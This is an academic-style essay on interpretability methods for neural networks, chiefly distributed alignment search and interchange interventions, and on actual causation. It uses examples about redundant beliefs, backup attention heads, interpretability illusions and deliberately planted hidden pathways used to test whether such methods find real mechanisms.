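The published experiment closest to a test of "belief A rather than belief B" concerns a conflict between the prompt and what a model learned in training. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave language models a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and then asked for the capital of France. A model that relied on the prompt would answer "London", and one that relied on its training would answer "Paris".

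The prompt also told the model either to use only the statement or to ignore it, so the inputs came in pairs that were identical except for this instruction. The researchers measured pair accuracy, which counts a question as correct only if the model gives the right answer under both instructions. A model that always follows the statement or always ignores it scores zero.

Minder and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B Instruct on 2,048 examples of the task. They assumed that any reasonable high-level model of the task would have at least three parts: finding the answer in the prompt, finding the answer in stored knowledge, and choosing between them. Replacing the attention outputs in layers 12 to 16 with those from a prompt with the opposite instruction was enough to switch the answer. But the answer from the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24, which suggests that the earlier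 layers carried the choice of source and later layers used it to retrieve an answer.

To find the choice itself, the researchers looked for a single direction in layer 16. They used a one-dimensional version of the DAS formula:

h_new = (I − P)h_base + P h_source, where P = uuᵀ

Here u is a vector of length 1, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along u. The two inputs had opposite instructions, and the researchers adjusted u until swapping this one component produced the answer that matched the source input's instruction.

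They next removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along u in one layer to a fixed value, either 6 to make the model follow the prompt or −6 to make it follow stored knowledge. This reproduced most of the instruction's effect, with the fine-tuned model reaching 83% pair accuracy, compared with 95% when it received written instructions.

The direction was not simply a product of the fine-tuning, since the same u gave a pair accuracy of 73% in the original Llama-3.1 8B Instruct without any examples of the task. In the base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, u scored 0% without examples but did well when the prompt included some. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. Across versions of Llama, performance was better in models whose values along u differed more between the two instructions, with a correlation of 0.908.

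Steering with the direction also worked on questions that needed an extra step. In one type, the model is told that London is the capital of France and that Tunis is in the same country as London, and must name the country Tunis is in. Steering also worked for arithmetic with altered facts, such as "5 = 9". Across these tasks, it worked as well as or better than the written instruction, although the models generally did better when they could copy the answer from the prompt.

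The variable that Minder and colleagues found acts as a switch that selects the source of the answer, rather than representing "London" or "Paris" itself. The same setting applies to questions about many subjects. If a network judging the butler had a similar switch between the hotel and the train, a researcher could learn a great deal from its setting. But such a switch may not exist, because a network that computes "H or T" can combine the two beliefs without choosing between them.

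Their task is also easier than Clouseau's case in one respect. The two sources give different answers, so we can already tell from the output which one the model followed, whereas in Clouseau's case both beliefs lead to the same verdict. The experiment adds an explanation of how the model chooses between the sources and a way to control that choice.

It is also doubtful that "London" expresses a belief. A student who answers a comprehension question "according to the passage" need not think the passage is true. The model's stored knowledge that Paris is the capital is a better candidate for what Chalmers calls a dispositional belief, one encoded in the weights. So the experiment distinguishes relying on stored knowledge from relying on a statement in the text, whether or not the model accepts that statement.

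### Three explanations for one pronoun

A network may also have more than two routes to an answer, and some may not involve anything like a belief. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies how models choose pronouns when a passage mentions more than one person. One passage uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer. The model then has to fill in the missing pronoun in a final sentence about the technician.

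A model that uses the pronoun paired with the technician in the passage will choose "they" (Trinley and colleagues call this group binding). One that repeats the most recent pronoun will choose "she" (recency), and one that follows a stereotype about technicians will choose "he" (stereotype). The stereotype comes from training, while the other two mechanisms draw on the passage.

They used Boundless DAS, the version that also learns how many coordinates to swap, to find a set of directions for each mechanism. To tell the mechanisms apart, they built three sets of 14,400 examples. In each set, two mechanisms predict the same pronoun for the source input, which is meant to isolate the third. The researchers then tested every set of directions on all three sets of examples, including those designed for the other mechanisms. For Gemma-2 9B, the IIA was:

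| Examples meant to isolate | Binding directions | Stereotype directions | Recency directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| recency | 26% | 14% | 99% |
| stereotype | 44% | 70% | 0% |
| binding | 51% | 70% | 12% |

The directions for recency pick out something different from the other two. They scored almost perfectly on the examples meant to isolate recency and very poorly on the others. The separation was less sharp in other models, but in all six for which Trinley and colleagues report this test, the recency directions did best on the recency examples.

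Binding and stereotype were much harder to separate. Their directions tended to do well or badly on the same examples, and in all six models the binding directions failed to score highest on the examples meant to isolate binding. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the two behave like one overlapping subspace. This may be because both link a pronoun to an occupation, binding because the passage has just connected them and stereotype because the training data often did.

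No single mechanism accounted for the models' behaviour, but a fitted mixture of all three accounted for between 91% and 99.5% of their predictions. DAS can therefore separate some rival explanations of an output even when several mechanisms are active in the same model. It was least successful at separating what the passage says about this technician from what the model has learned about technicians in general, the pair that most resembles a choice between two beliefs. If the passage had called the technician "he", both would have led to the same pronoun, and the directions for the two overlapped too much to show which one the model had used.

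## When either belief would have been enough

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) distinguishes type causality, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, such as David's smoking causing his cancer last year. The claim that a network relies on H when it judges butlers is about type causality, while the claim that H produced the network's verdict on this butler is about actual causality.

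Interchange intervention accuracy is an average over many pairs of inputs, so it supports a general claim about the system more directly than a claim about one verdict, which may be an exception. To explain one verdict, a researcher should use the input that produced it as the base every time and vary only the source. But when the system held two beliefs and either was enough to produce the verdict, even these swaps can mislead.

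### Two programs with the same answers

Suppose a network computes L by the rule "H or T", with H = T = 1 in the base input and H = T = 0 in the source input. Swapping either belief alone leaves L at 1, because the other belief is still 1. Swapping both changes L to 0.

The verdict is overdetermined because both beliefs were present and either alone would have produced it. Someone who counted a belief as used only if swapping it alone changed the verdict would conclude that the network used neither, even though swapping both changes the verdict.

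Now take a network that follows the same rule by checking the hotel first, and the train only if necessary. The variable K records whether the belief about the train has taken over:

K = (not H) and T
L = H or K

The three swaps above have the same results in this program. Setting H to 0 changes K to 1, which keeps L at 1, but K was 0 in the actual run. If a researcher sets H to 0 and also holds K at 0, L becomes 0. H was therefore the cause, and the belief about the train could have produced the verdict but did not. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

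To run this test on a network, a researcher swaps H as usual but keeps the part carrying K at its activations from the base run.

A perfect score does not distinguish the two programs either. A high-level model can leave out variables, so a model with only H, T and L and the rule "H or T" also exactly describes a network that contains K. To find out whether H pre-empted T, the researcher has to include K in the high-level model and locate it in the network.

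### The Halpern–Pearl definition of an actual cause

Lawyers often use a "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Halpern illustrates its weakness with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw, but her throw is still the cause.

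Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that handles such cases. In a given causal model and situation, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and the outcome both occurred.
2. For some permitted way of fixing other variables, changing X would have prevented the outcome.
3. X = x contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a cigarette caused a fire, "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" is not a cause of it.

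The versions of the definition differ over what the second condition permits. The original version lets us give other variables values that they did not actually have. It adds a safeguard: with those values in place and X at its actual value, the outcome must still occur, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values. Halpern's modified version of 2015 only lets us hold other variables at the values they actually had. (An update in 2005 strengthened the safeguard, but it gives the same verdicts as the original here.)

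Under "H or T", the original version counts H as a cause, because changing H would have changed the verdict if T had been 0. It counts T as a cause for the same reason. The modified version doesn't let us set T to 0 while testing H, since T was actually 1. Only changing both beliefs prevents the verdict, so the pair is the cause, and each belief is part of a cause.

In the program with K, both versions count H as the only cause. The modified version reaches this result by holding K at 0. The original version excludes T because T fails the safeguard. T passes the main test, since it would have made a difference if H had been 0. But if we put K back to its actual value of 0 with H still at 0, L becomes 0 even though T is 1.

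| Program, with H = T = 1 | Original version | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| L = H and T | H is a cause, and so is T | H is a cause, and so is T |
| L = H or T | H is a cause, and so is T | only the pair is a cause |
| L = H or K, where K = (not H) and T | only H is a cause | only H is a cause |

The modified version has the advantage of distinguishing "H and T" from "H or T". The original is closer to the everyday view that Clouseau may have relied on both beliefs. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one, and thinks the best we can do is show that a definition is useful.

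Adding intermediate steps to a model can also change what counts as a cause. Suppose "H or T" works through three intermediate variables, one for "only H", one for "only T" and one for "both". If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and set H to 0, the output becomes 0. Even the modified version therefore counts H as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to T. Halpern considers this desirable, because a modeller who includes the steps presumably cares how the outcome came about. For a network, the choice of steps is partly a matter of evidence, since a researcher can test whether any activations behave like K or like the variable for "both".

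Even a correct set of equations may not be enough to identify a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which is the same rule as "H or T" with both conditions true. Yet most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that there must be more to causality than the equations, and added information about what normally happens. This does not help with Clouseau, because lacking one of his beliefs would be no more normal than lacking the other.

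Researchers have begun to apply the modified version to individual outputs. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) uses it for single neural network predictions. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan because of her gender, but who would otherwise have been refused because of a failed credit check. Changing only her gender in the model does not change the decision, because the model then recomputes the credit check, which she fails. Changing her gender while holding the variable for a failed check at its actual value shows that her gender was the cause.

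### Causes that single interventions miss

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes because it usually changes one component at a time. He describes two neurons that each push a third close to its maximum. Removing either one barely affects the third, so a researcher could conclude that neither matters. *Representation in large language models* warns, for the same reason, that unchanged behaviour after an intervention doesn't show that a component had no role.

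Measuring probabilities instead of verdicts helps only partly. Suppose a network calls the butler a liar if 3H + T is above 0.5. With both beliefs present, the score is 4. Removing H lowers it to 1 and removing T lowers it to 3, so H contributed more to the score, but either belief alone was enough for the verdict.

Mueller recommends intervening on sets of components and activating inactive ones. In the butler example, inserting H = 1 into a run with H = T = 0 changes the verdict to 1, which shows that H is sufficient. Inserting T = 1 likewise shows that T is sufficient, under both "H or T" and the program with K. These insertions identify causes that removal misses, but they don't show which belief pre-empted the other.

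He also says that simple removal would find the active cause in a case of pre-emption, but this is true only if the backup compensates incompletely. In the program with K, the backup compensates fully, so removing H alone does not change the output.

### Redundancy and self-repair in language models

Much of the evidence for backups comes from sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a model should complete with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, three attention heads, separate units within attention layers, do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one by only 0.28, from 2.57. The preference is measured as a difference in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Eight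 other heads compensate, and removing them along with the first three does 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together.

Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of each component in the intact model can fail to distinguish a fully dormant backup from a component that does nothing. They therefore compare the effect of removing each head before and after removing the three main ones. This comparison scored 0.94 at identifying the eight known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the result depended on which heads they removed, not just on the amount of damage.

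They then removed the main heads while freezing the outputs of the backups they had identified at their original values, and the preference for the right name fell sharply. This intervention is the same operation as setting H to 0 while holding K at its actual value.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that compensating components are dormant until something fails. On their account, many of them oppose the main signal all the time, and removing that signal also removes the opposition. They tested four models with seven to nine billion weights on judging statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by degrees, and measured how much each of 81 other components then contributed:

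contribution = baseline + slope × strength of the signal

The contribution of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise, whereas that of a constant opponent should follow a straight line. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those 68 opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at new strengths fairly well. The new strengths lay between the old ones, so the test supports a smooth response without ruling out every other smooth curve. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that could be tested on the name task followed the same linear pattern, and all seven opposed the signal.

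Both kinds of response may occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair on the name task. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer, and 0.51 came from a net increase in the contributions of other components. Most of the rest came from the way the model rescales its final activations.

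Repair was weaker in larger models. After damage of 0.5 logits, a Pythia model with 410 million weights recovered completely, while one with 12 billion still had 0.38 of the loss. Single interventions may therefore miss fewer causes in larger models, although Pythia dates from 2023 and the result concerns one simple task.

It is less clear whether language models contain true overdetermination, where both causes are active at once. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for connections in GPT-2 small that behave like an "or". Removing one such connection had little effect, but restoring one in a run on an altered input had an effect. A pre-empted backup would produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that both causes were active. Almost all the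 connections also came from components with the same function. Two heads that both copy "Mary" are more like two copies of one belief than like separate beliefs about a hotel and a train.

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found redundancy between routes that use different information. They gave models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea" and asked what Tim loves. A model could find "tea" by its position in the list, by looking up what goes with "Tim", or by following a pointer to the word "tea" itself. Because all three routes lead to "tea", the researchers chose a source input that would make the routes give different answers after the swap. In the source list, Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was what Ann loves. With this source, the position route predicts "jam", the name route predicts "ale" and the pointer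 predicts "pie".

Across nine models, all three routes affected the answer. In one model with lists of 20 statements, position largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. A high-level model that added weighted contributions from the three routes matched that model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A high-level model that used position alone scored 0.44. These are averages over many swaps in which the routes disagreed. They show how strongly each route affects the model's answer, but in an ordinary run, where all three favour "tea", more than one may have been enough to produce it.

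### Which swaps tell the cases apart

The next table compares three networks in the run where H = T = 1. "Backup" means K in the network that checks the hotel first, and the corresponding variable, (not T) and H, in the network that checks the train first. Each cell gives the verdict after the intervention.

| Intervention | H or T, no backup | Hotel checked first | Train checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
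| set H to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set T to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| set both to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| set H to 0 and hold the backup at 0 | not possible | 0 | 1 |
| set T to 0 and hold the backup at 0 | not possible | 1 | 0 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the networks, and they require the researcher to have found the backup. Failing to find a backup is weak evidence that none exists.

The researcher must also hold the right part. A constant opponent of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe carries no belief about the train, but holding it in place keeps its opposition at full strength and may reverse the verdict. The researcher can check for this by setting both H and T to 0. K should then stay at 0, whereas an opponent of H would change whether or not T was present.

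Another difficulty is that no input produces the combination H = 0, T = 1 and K = 0, because K would normally become 1. A changed verdict could therefore depend on a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs. Liu and Chen (2026) demonstrate this possibility in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*.

If a network computes "H or T" in one step, no combination of swaps can single out either the hotel belief or the train belief as the one that drove the verdict. Exchanging H and T leaves the rule unchanged, so every result for H has an identical counterpart for T. Under the original definition, each belief caused the verdict, while under the modified definition only the two together did.

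## Interventions that create states the network never enters

To distinguish the belief about the hotel from the belief about the train, a researcher has to change one and leave the other alone. If the two beliefs agree on every input, this always produces a combination that never occurs in the network otherwise, such as H = 0 and T = 1, and training has not determined what the network does in that state.

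The network whose two units have the activations u = H + T and v = H − T shows how this can mislead. Since H and T always agree, v is always 0. Suppose that a later unit computes r = ReLU(−v), and that the network judges the butler a liar if y is above 0, where:

y = u − 0.5 + w × r

Because r is 0 for both inputs, backpropagation never changes its weight w, which keeps its random starting value. The table gives y for two possible values of w:

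| State | u | v | r | y if w = 0 | y if w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| both beliefs (occurs) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| neither belief (occurs) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| only the train, after swapping H | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| only the hotel, after swapping T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If w is 0, the swaps fit the rule "H or T". If w is −1, they fit L = H, and a researcher would report that the network relies on the hotel. Yet the two networks compute identical numbers for every input they receive. They differ only in w, the weight of unit r, and r is always 0 when the network judges the butler. If the researcher holds r at 0 during the swap, the network with w = −1 also keeps its verdict.

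### A learned direction that works through a silent unit

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that DAS can find directions that work in this way. They illustrate the problem with a network that copies a number x to its output using three hidden units. The weights into the units are 1, 0 and 1, and the weights out of them are 0, 2 and 1:

h = (x, 0, x)
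y = 0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The first unit carries x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

For a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). A swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, an equal mixture of the first two units, replaces the base's coordinate of 1/√2 with the source's coordinate of 5/√2. This increase of 4/√2 adds 2 to each of the two units, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

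| What the researcher swaps | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Swapping the mixed direction controls the output as well as swapping the third unit does, even though swapping both of the mixed direction's units has no effect. The first unit's activity distinguishes the inputs, and the swap converts that difference into activity in the second unit, which is never active in a normal run. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

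Makelov and colleagues then looked for it in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a sentence about Mary and John with the name that appears only once. Earlier research found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this to pick the other name. The fully connected layer in block 8 lies between these two groups and seemed to contribute little. The researchers nevertheless used DAS to learn a direction in that layer's hidden activations for the repeated name's position. They also learned one in the residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its results.

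The experiment measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it on average. The experiment also removed from each direction the part that the relevant later weights ignore. All the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
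|---|---|---|
| fully connected layer, all hidden activations | −8% | 0% |
| learned direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| residual stream, whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same direction without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the hidden activations of the fully connected layer made the model slightly more confident of the right name. Swapping only the activations along one direction in that layer cut the model's preference for that name almost in half. Removing the part of this direction that cannot influence anything by itself eliminated most of the effect. The effect of the direction in the residual stream depended very little on such a part.

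As a further control, Makelov and colleagues replaced the fully connected layer's weights with random ones of a similar size, trained a direction on the resulting activations, and added its effect to the real layer's output. This direction reduced the preference even more than the original had. The original direction's success cannot show what the layer learned, because a direction trained using random weights also succeeded.

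The same thing can happen with stored facts. In GPT-2 XL, swapping activations along certain directions in fully connected layers made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Removing the part of each direction that the rest of the network ignores eliminated the effect, as did swapping the whole layer's activations instead. Swaps along such directions are closely related to a popular way of editing facts by changing a layer's weights, which helps explain why those edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

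### The reply from the developers of the method

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the researchers who developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion also rejects the genuine route in the three-unit network. The direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which has no effect on the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that using only the second part raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

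Their figure depends on leaving (0, 0.4, 0.2) at its shortened length. Swaps along a direction normally use a vector of length 1, and rescaling to that length gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make its result worse, but the arithmetic does not support this. However, the mixed direction also passes after rescaling, because in this network the part of any direction that can affect the output lies along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, both directions fail, so neither form of the test can separate them here. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions of the fully connected layer's activations can affect the layer's output.

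The deeper disagreement is about what the network is doing. One can rewrite the output of the three-unit network like this:

y = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, the mixed direction carries x to the output and another direction cancels it. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the routes is artificial in such a small network, and that there is no agreed definition of a mechanism's true explanation. But they think cancelling signals are unlikely in GPT-2. By their argument, every fully connected layer between two components that communicate should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as ordinary facts about how activations are arranged, which a good method should reveal.

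They also dispute the experiments, because they see a swap that changes 4.2% of answers, in a model that is right 91.6% of the time, as a failure to find anything. The preference for the right name can fall by a large percentage without changing the answer, for example when the name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average preference was about 3.3 logits, so a reduction of nearly half is substantial. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a signal, and that three with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

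The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts and may do nothing more than produce the other answer.

Both sides found that DAS works well in the residual stream after block 8, where Wu and colleagues measured an accuracy of about 70%. They still disagree about whether the direction in the fully connected layer is a discovery or an artefact. For a claim about which belief a network used, the random-weight control matters more than what the direction is called, because if the same search would succeed in a layer with random weights, its success is not evidence that the layer holds the belief.

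### When leaving the natural states does harm

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that swapping coordinates between natural states will usually produce unnatural states if a researcher tries enough pairs. Suppose a network's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

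Swapping coordinates between natural states is guaranteed to produce another natural state only when the natural states fill a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, because such a box contains every combination of the values it allows. Two beliefs that always agree are far from meeting this condition. Their only natural states are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so every swap that changes one belief without the other produces a state the network never enters.

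Grant and colleagues also measured the distance between natural and altered activations in three common methods, including Boundless DAS. In all three, the altered activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other. A departure from the natural states can be harmless, so Grant and colleagues don't conclude that the published results are wrong.

An intervention that creates a state the network never enters is harmless if it changes only what later layers ignore. It can also be harmless if it separates two variables that normally vary together, when one of them affects the output only through its sign. Suppose a network is more confident about the train whenever it is more confident about the hotel, but its verdict depends only on whether its confidence about the train is above zero. Combining high confidence about the hotel with confidence about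 the train that is low but still above zero creates a new state, but the verdict correctly stays the same.

The new state causes harm when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention. The unit r is an example. Grant and colleagues construct a similar case for a method that adds the average difference between two classes of input. In one of their two examples, the classification changes only because of a unit that is inactive on every natural input.

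An altered state can also have effects that the experiment does not show. In another of their examples, the same change produces the expected answer in some contexts and a third, unrelated answer in others. They recommend testing an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations from their natural range.

Whether it matters that an intervention creates a state the network never enters depends on the claim being tested. With w = −1, removing H changes the verdict, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the network. An interventionist could also say that H is a cause of the verdict, since changing H would change it. But the question about Clouseau is how he reached his verdict while holding both beliefs, and r played no part in that.

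To keep interventions closer to natural states, Grant and colleagues add a term to the loss that DAS minimises:

total loss = ε × (distance from a natural example) + DAS loss

The natural example is an average of real activation vectors with the values the swap should produce. The number ε sets how much the distance from this example counts. When Alpaca judged whether a price lay between two limits, small values of ε brought the activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. In a synthetic task, a version that used only the distance reduced the departure along the relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also transferred better to examples of a different kind.

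This remedy isn't available if H and T always agree, because it needs a natural example with H = 0 and T = 1, and no input would provide one. Grant and colleagues also warn that a hidden pathway may be active even when the departure is smaller.

### Planting the hidden pathways

Nobody knows in advance which successful swaps in a real network depend on hidden pathways. Liu and Chen therefore built such pathways into four language models, the largest with about seven billion weights. The added pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so the models behaved as before, but they could become active when an intervention pushed later layers out of their usual state. Liu and Chen could then switch the pathways off to find out whether a successful swap had depended on them.

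Liu and Chen ran about 1.4 million interventions across 928 configurations. The tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Three of the four kinds of planted pathway pushed at least one unit beyond its natural range. The fourth spread its effect over 128 existing units and kept each within its range, so only the combination was unnatural.

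DAS relied heavily on the first three kinds. On the pronoun task, between 81% and 100% of its successes owed more than half of their margin to a planted pathway. In GPT-2 small, for example, DAS succeeded in about 90% of cases, and at least 90% of those successes depended mostly on a planted pathway. On the verb task, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 configurations to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. High interchange intervention accuracy is not evidence about the natural mechanism when the search can find an easier route.

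They also restricted DAS to directions where it should have failed, excluding the main directions of variation and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. On the pronoun task, it still succeeded in 8% to 26% of cases, mostly through the planted pathways. So a researcher may appear to find a belief in activations that do not carry it.

Measuring the distance between altered and natural activations did not identify these false successes. Two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The false successes tended to be closer to the natural activations than the real successes were, perhaps because a small change was enough to trigger a planted pathway.

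A better test measures what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen repeated each intervention while keeping later units within the ranges they have in natural runs with the same answer, which is like holding r at 0, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the first three kinds of pathway, but only 0.39 to 0.70 for the fourth in the three larger models. A version that also compared combinations of activations scored 0.73 to 0.85 in most of those cases but remained at chance for pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B.

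The fourth kind most resembles the problem with H and T. The belief that the hotel is open and the belief that the train is cancelled each occur naturally, but not together. The best available test is therefore least reliable in the case most important for telling two beliefs apart.

Liu and Chen also penalized unnatural activity in later layers while DAS was learning. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, this reduced the share of successes that depended mainly on the first three kinds of pathway from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they again excluded the genuine directions, at least 92% of the remaining successes still relied on planted pathways, so the penalty helps only if there is a genuine mechanism for DAS to find.

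Planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their natural range. The restricted search in Qwen2.5-7B was an exception, with about 30% of successes on the verb task relying on such units in some configurations. The low figures are reassuring about single units, but they don't rule out unnatural combinations, because the same check had caught at most 2.6% of the false successes that depended on one.

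### When a part has more effect than the whole

A related oddity appears on CausalGym, a benchmark for methods of this kind, where the typical score of DAS is two to three times that of swapping the whole activation vector at the same place. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask how one direction in a vector can have more effect than the vector that contains it.

Their answer is that the effects of perpendicular parts approximately add up to the effect of the whole. A part can exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back. In the three-unit network the sum is exact. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, swapping all three units raises the output by 4:

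| Direction | Change in output |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| all three together | +4 |

Intervening on the first two units together has an effect of 0, while intervening on only the mixed direction within them has an effect of 4. The fully connected layer in GPT-2 shows the same pattern, with an effect of −8% for the whole layer and 46.7% for one direction in it. If the effects add up there too, the rest of the layer has an effect of about −55 percentage points.

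DAS tends to select such directions because its usual loss keeps falling as the predicted answer becomes more probable, even after the swap has had as much effect as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on choosing between "great" and "terrible" at the end of a film review. Swapping along the learned direction in the last vector before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the whole review. Across six small models, the figure ranged from 2.0 to 4.8 times.

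When DAS was trained to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of to produce the largest effect it could, the learned effects came close to that target across 14 models. Only the loss had changed, so most of the excess came from the way DAS was trained. Earlier in the network, DAS with its usual loss also had a larger effect than swapping the whole vector at most places, including some where swapping the whole vector had no significant effect.

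Interchange intervention accuracy can miss this excess because it measures only whether the answer changed. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of copying the whole vector, which requires no training. The comparison is fair when the high-level model predicts the source input's own answer. Under the claim that L = H, for example, removing H should have the same effect as copying the whole vector from an input with neither belief, so an effect three times as large would be suspicious. The comparison isn't fair for a swap of H in a network that follows L = T, because only copying the whole vector should change the verdict.

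### Checks for a claim about belief use

Suppose that DAS has found a direction for H, and that removing H changes the verdict while removing T does not. Before concluding that the network relies on its belief about the hotel, a researcher should check several things:

1. *Real inputs that separate the beliefs.* The researcher can tell the system that the hotel has closed while the train still runs, and the reverse. After a swap to the same combination, both the verdict and the activity of later layers should resemble those that the real input produces.
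2. *The place and the direction.* A vector through which all the relevant information must pass, such as the residual stream at the right word, is safer than a side branch. The effect should also survive when the researcher removes any part of the direction that later layers ignore.
3. *Later units.* The verdict should still change when the researcher keeps later units within their natural ranges. If the change disappears, it may have come from a hidden pathway, although other components can also compensate for the restriction.
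4. *The size of the effect.* Where the predicted answer is the source's own, the direction should not have much more effect than the whole vector.
5. *A search that ought to fail.* The same procedure should find little in a layer with random weights or in activations that cannot carry the belief.

The first check is the most valuable because it gives an example of natural behaviour instead of a guess about it. If no input can separate the beliefs, the other checks still help, but they can all miss a pathway that responds only to the unusual combination. A successful swap then shows what the network would do if it held one belief without the other, which may differ from what it did when it held both.

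## Different algorithms that fit the same network

A high-level model may predict the result of every swap and pass every check for hidden pathways, and a different model may do the same. Two models of one network can differ in three ways:

- *In detail.* The rule "H or T" and the program with K can both describe the same network, but only the program shows which belief pre-empted the other.
- *In place.* A network may store the belief about the hotel at one word and copy it to another, so that researchers can find the same algorithm in either location. They may have to change both copies to see an effect, but the algorithm still names the same belief.
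- *In their intermediate steps.* Two models may disagree about what the network works out on the way to its answer.

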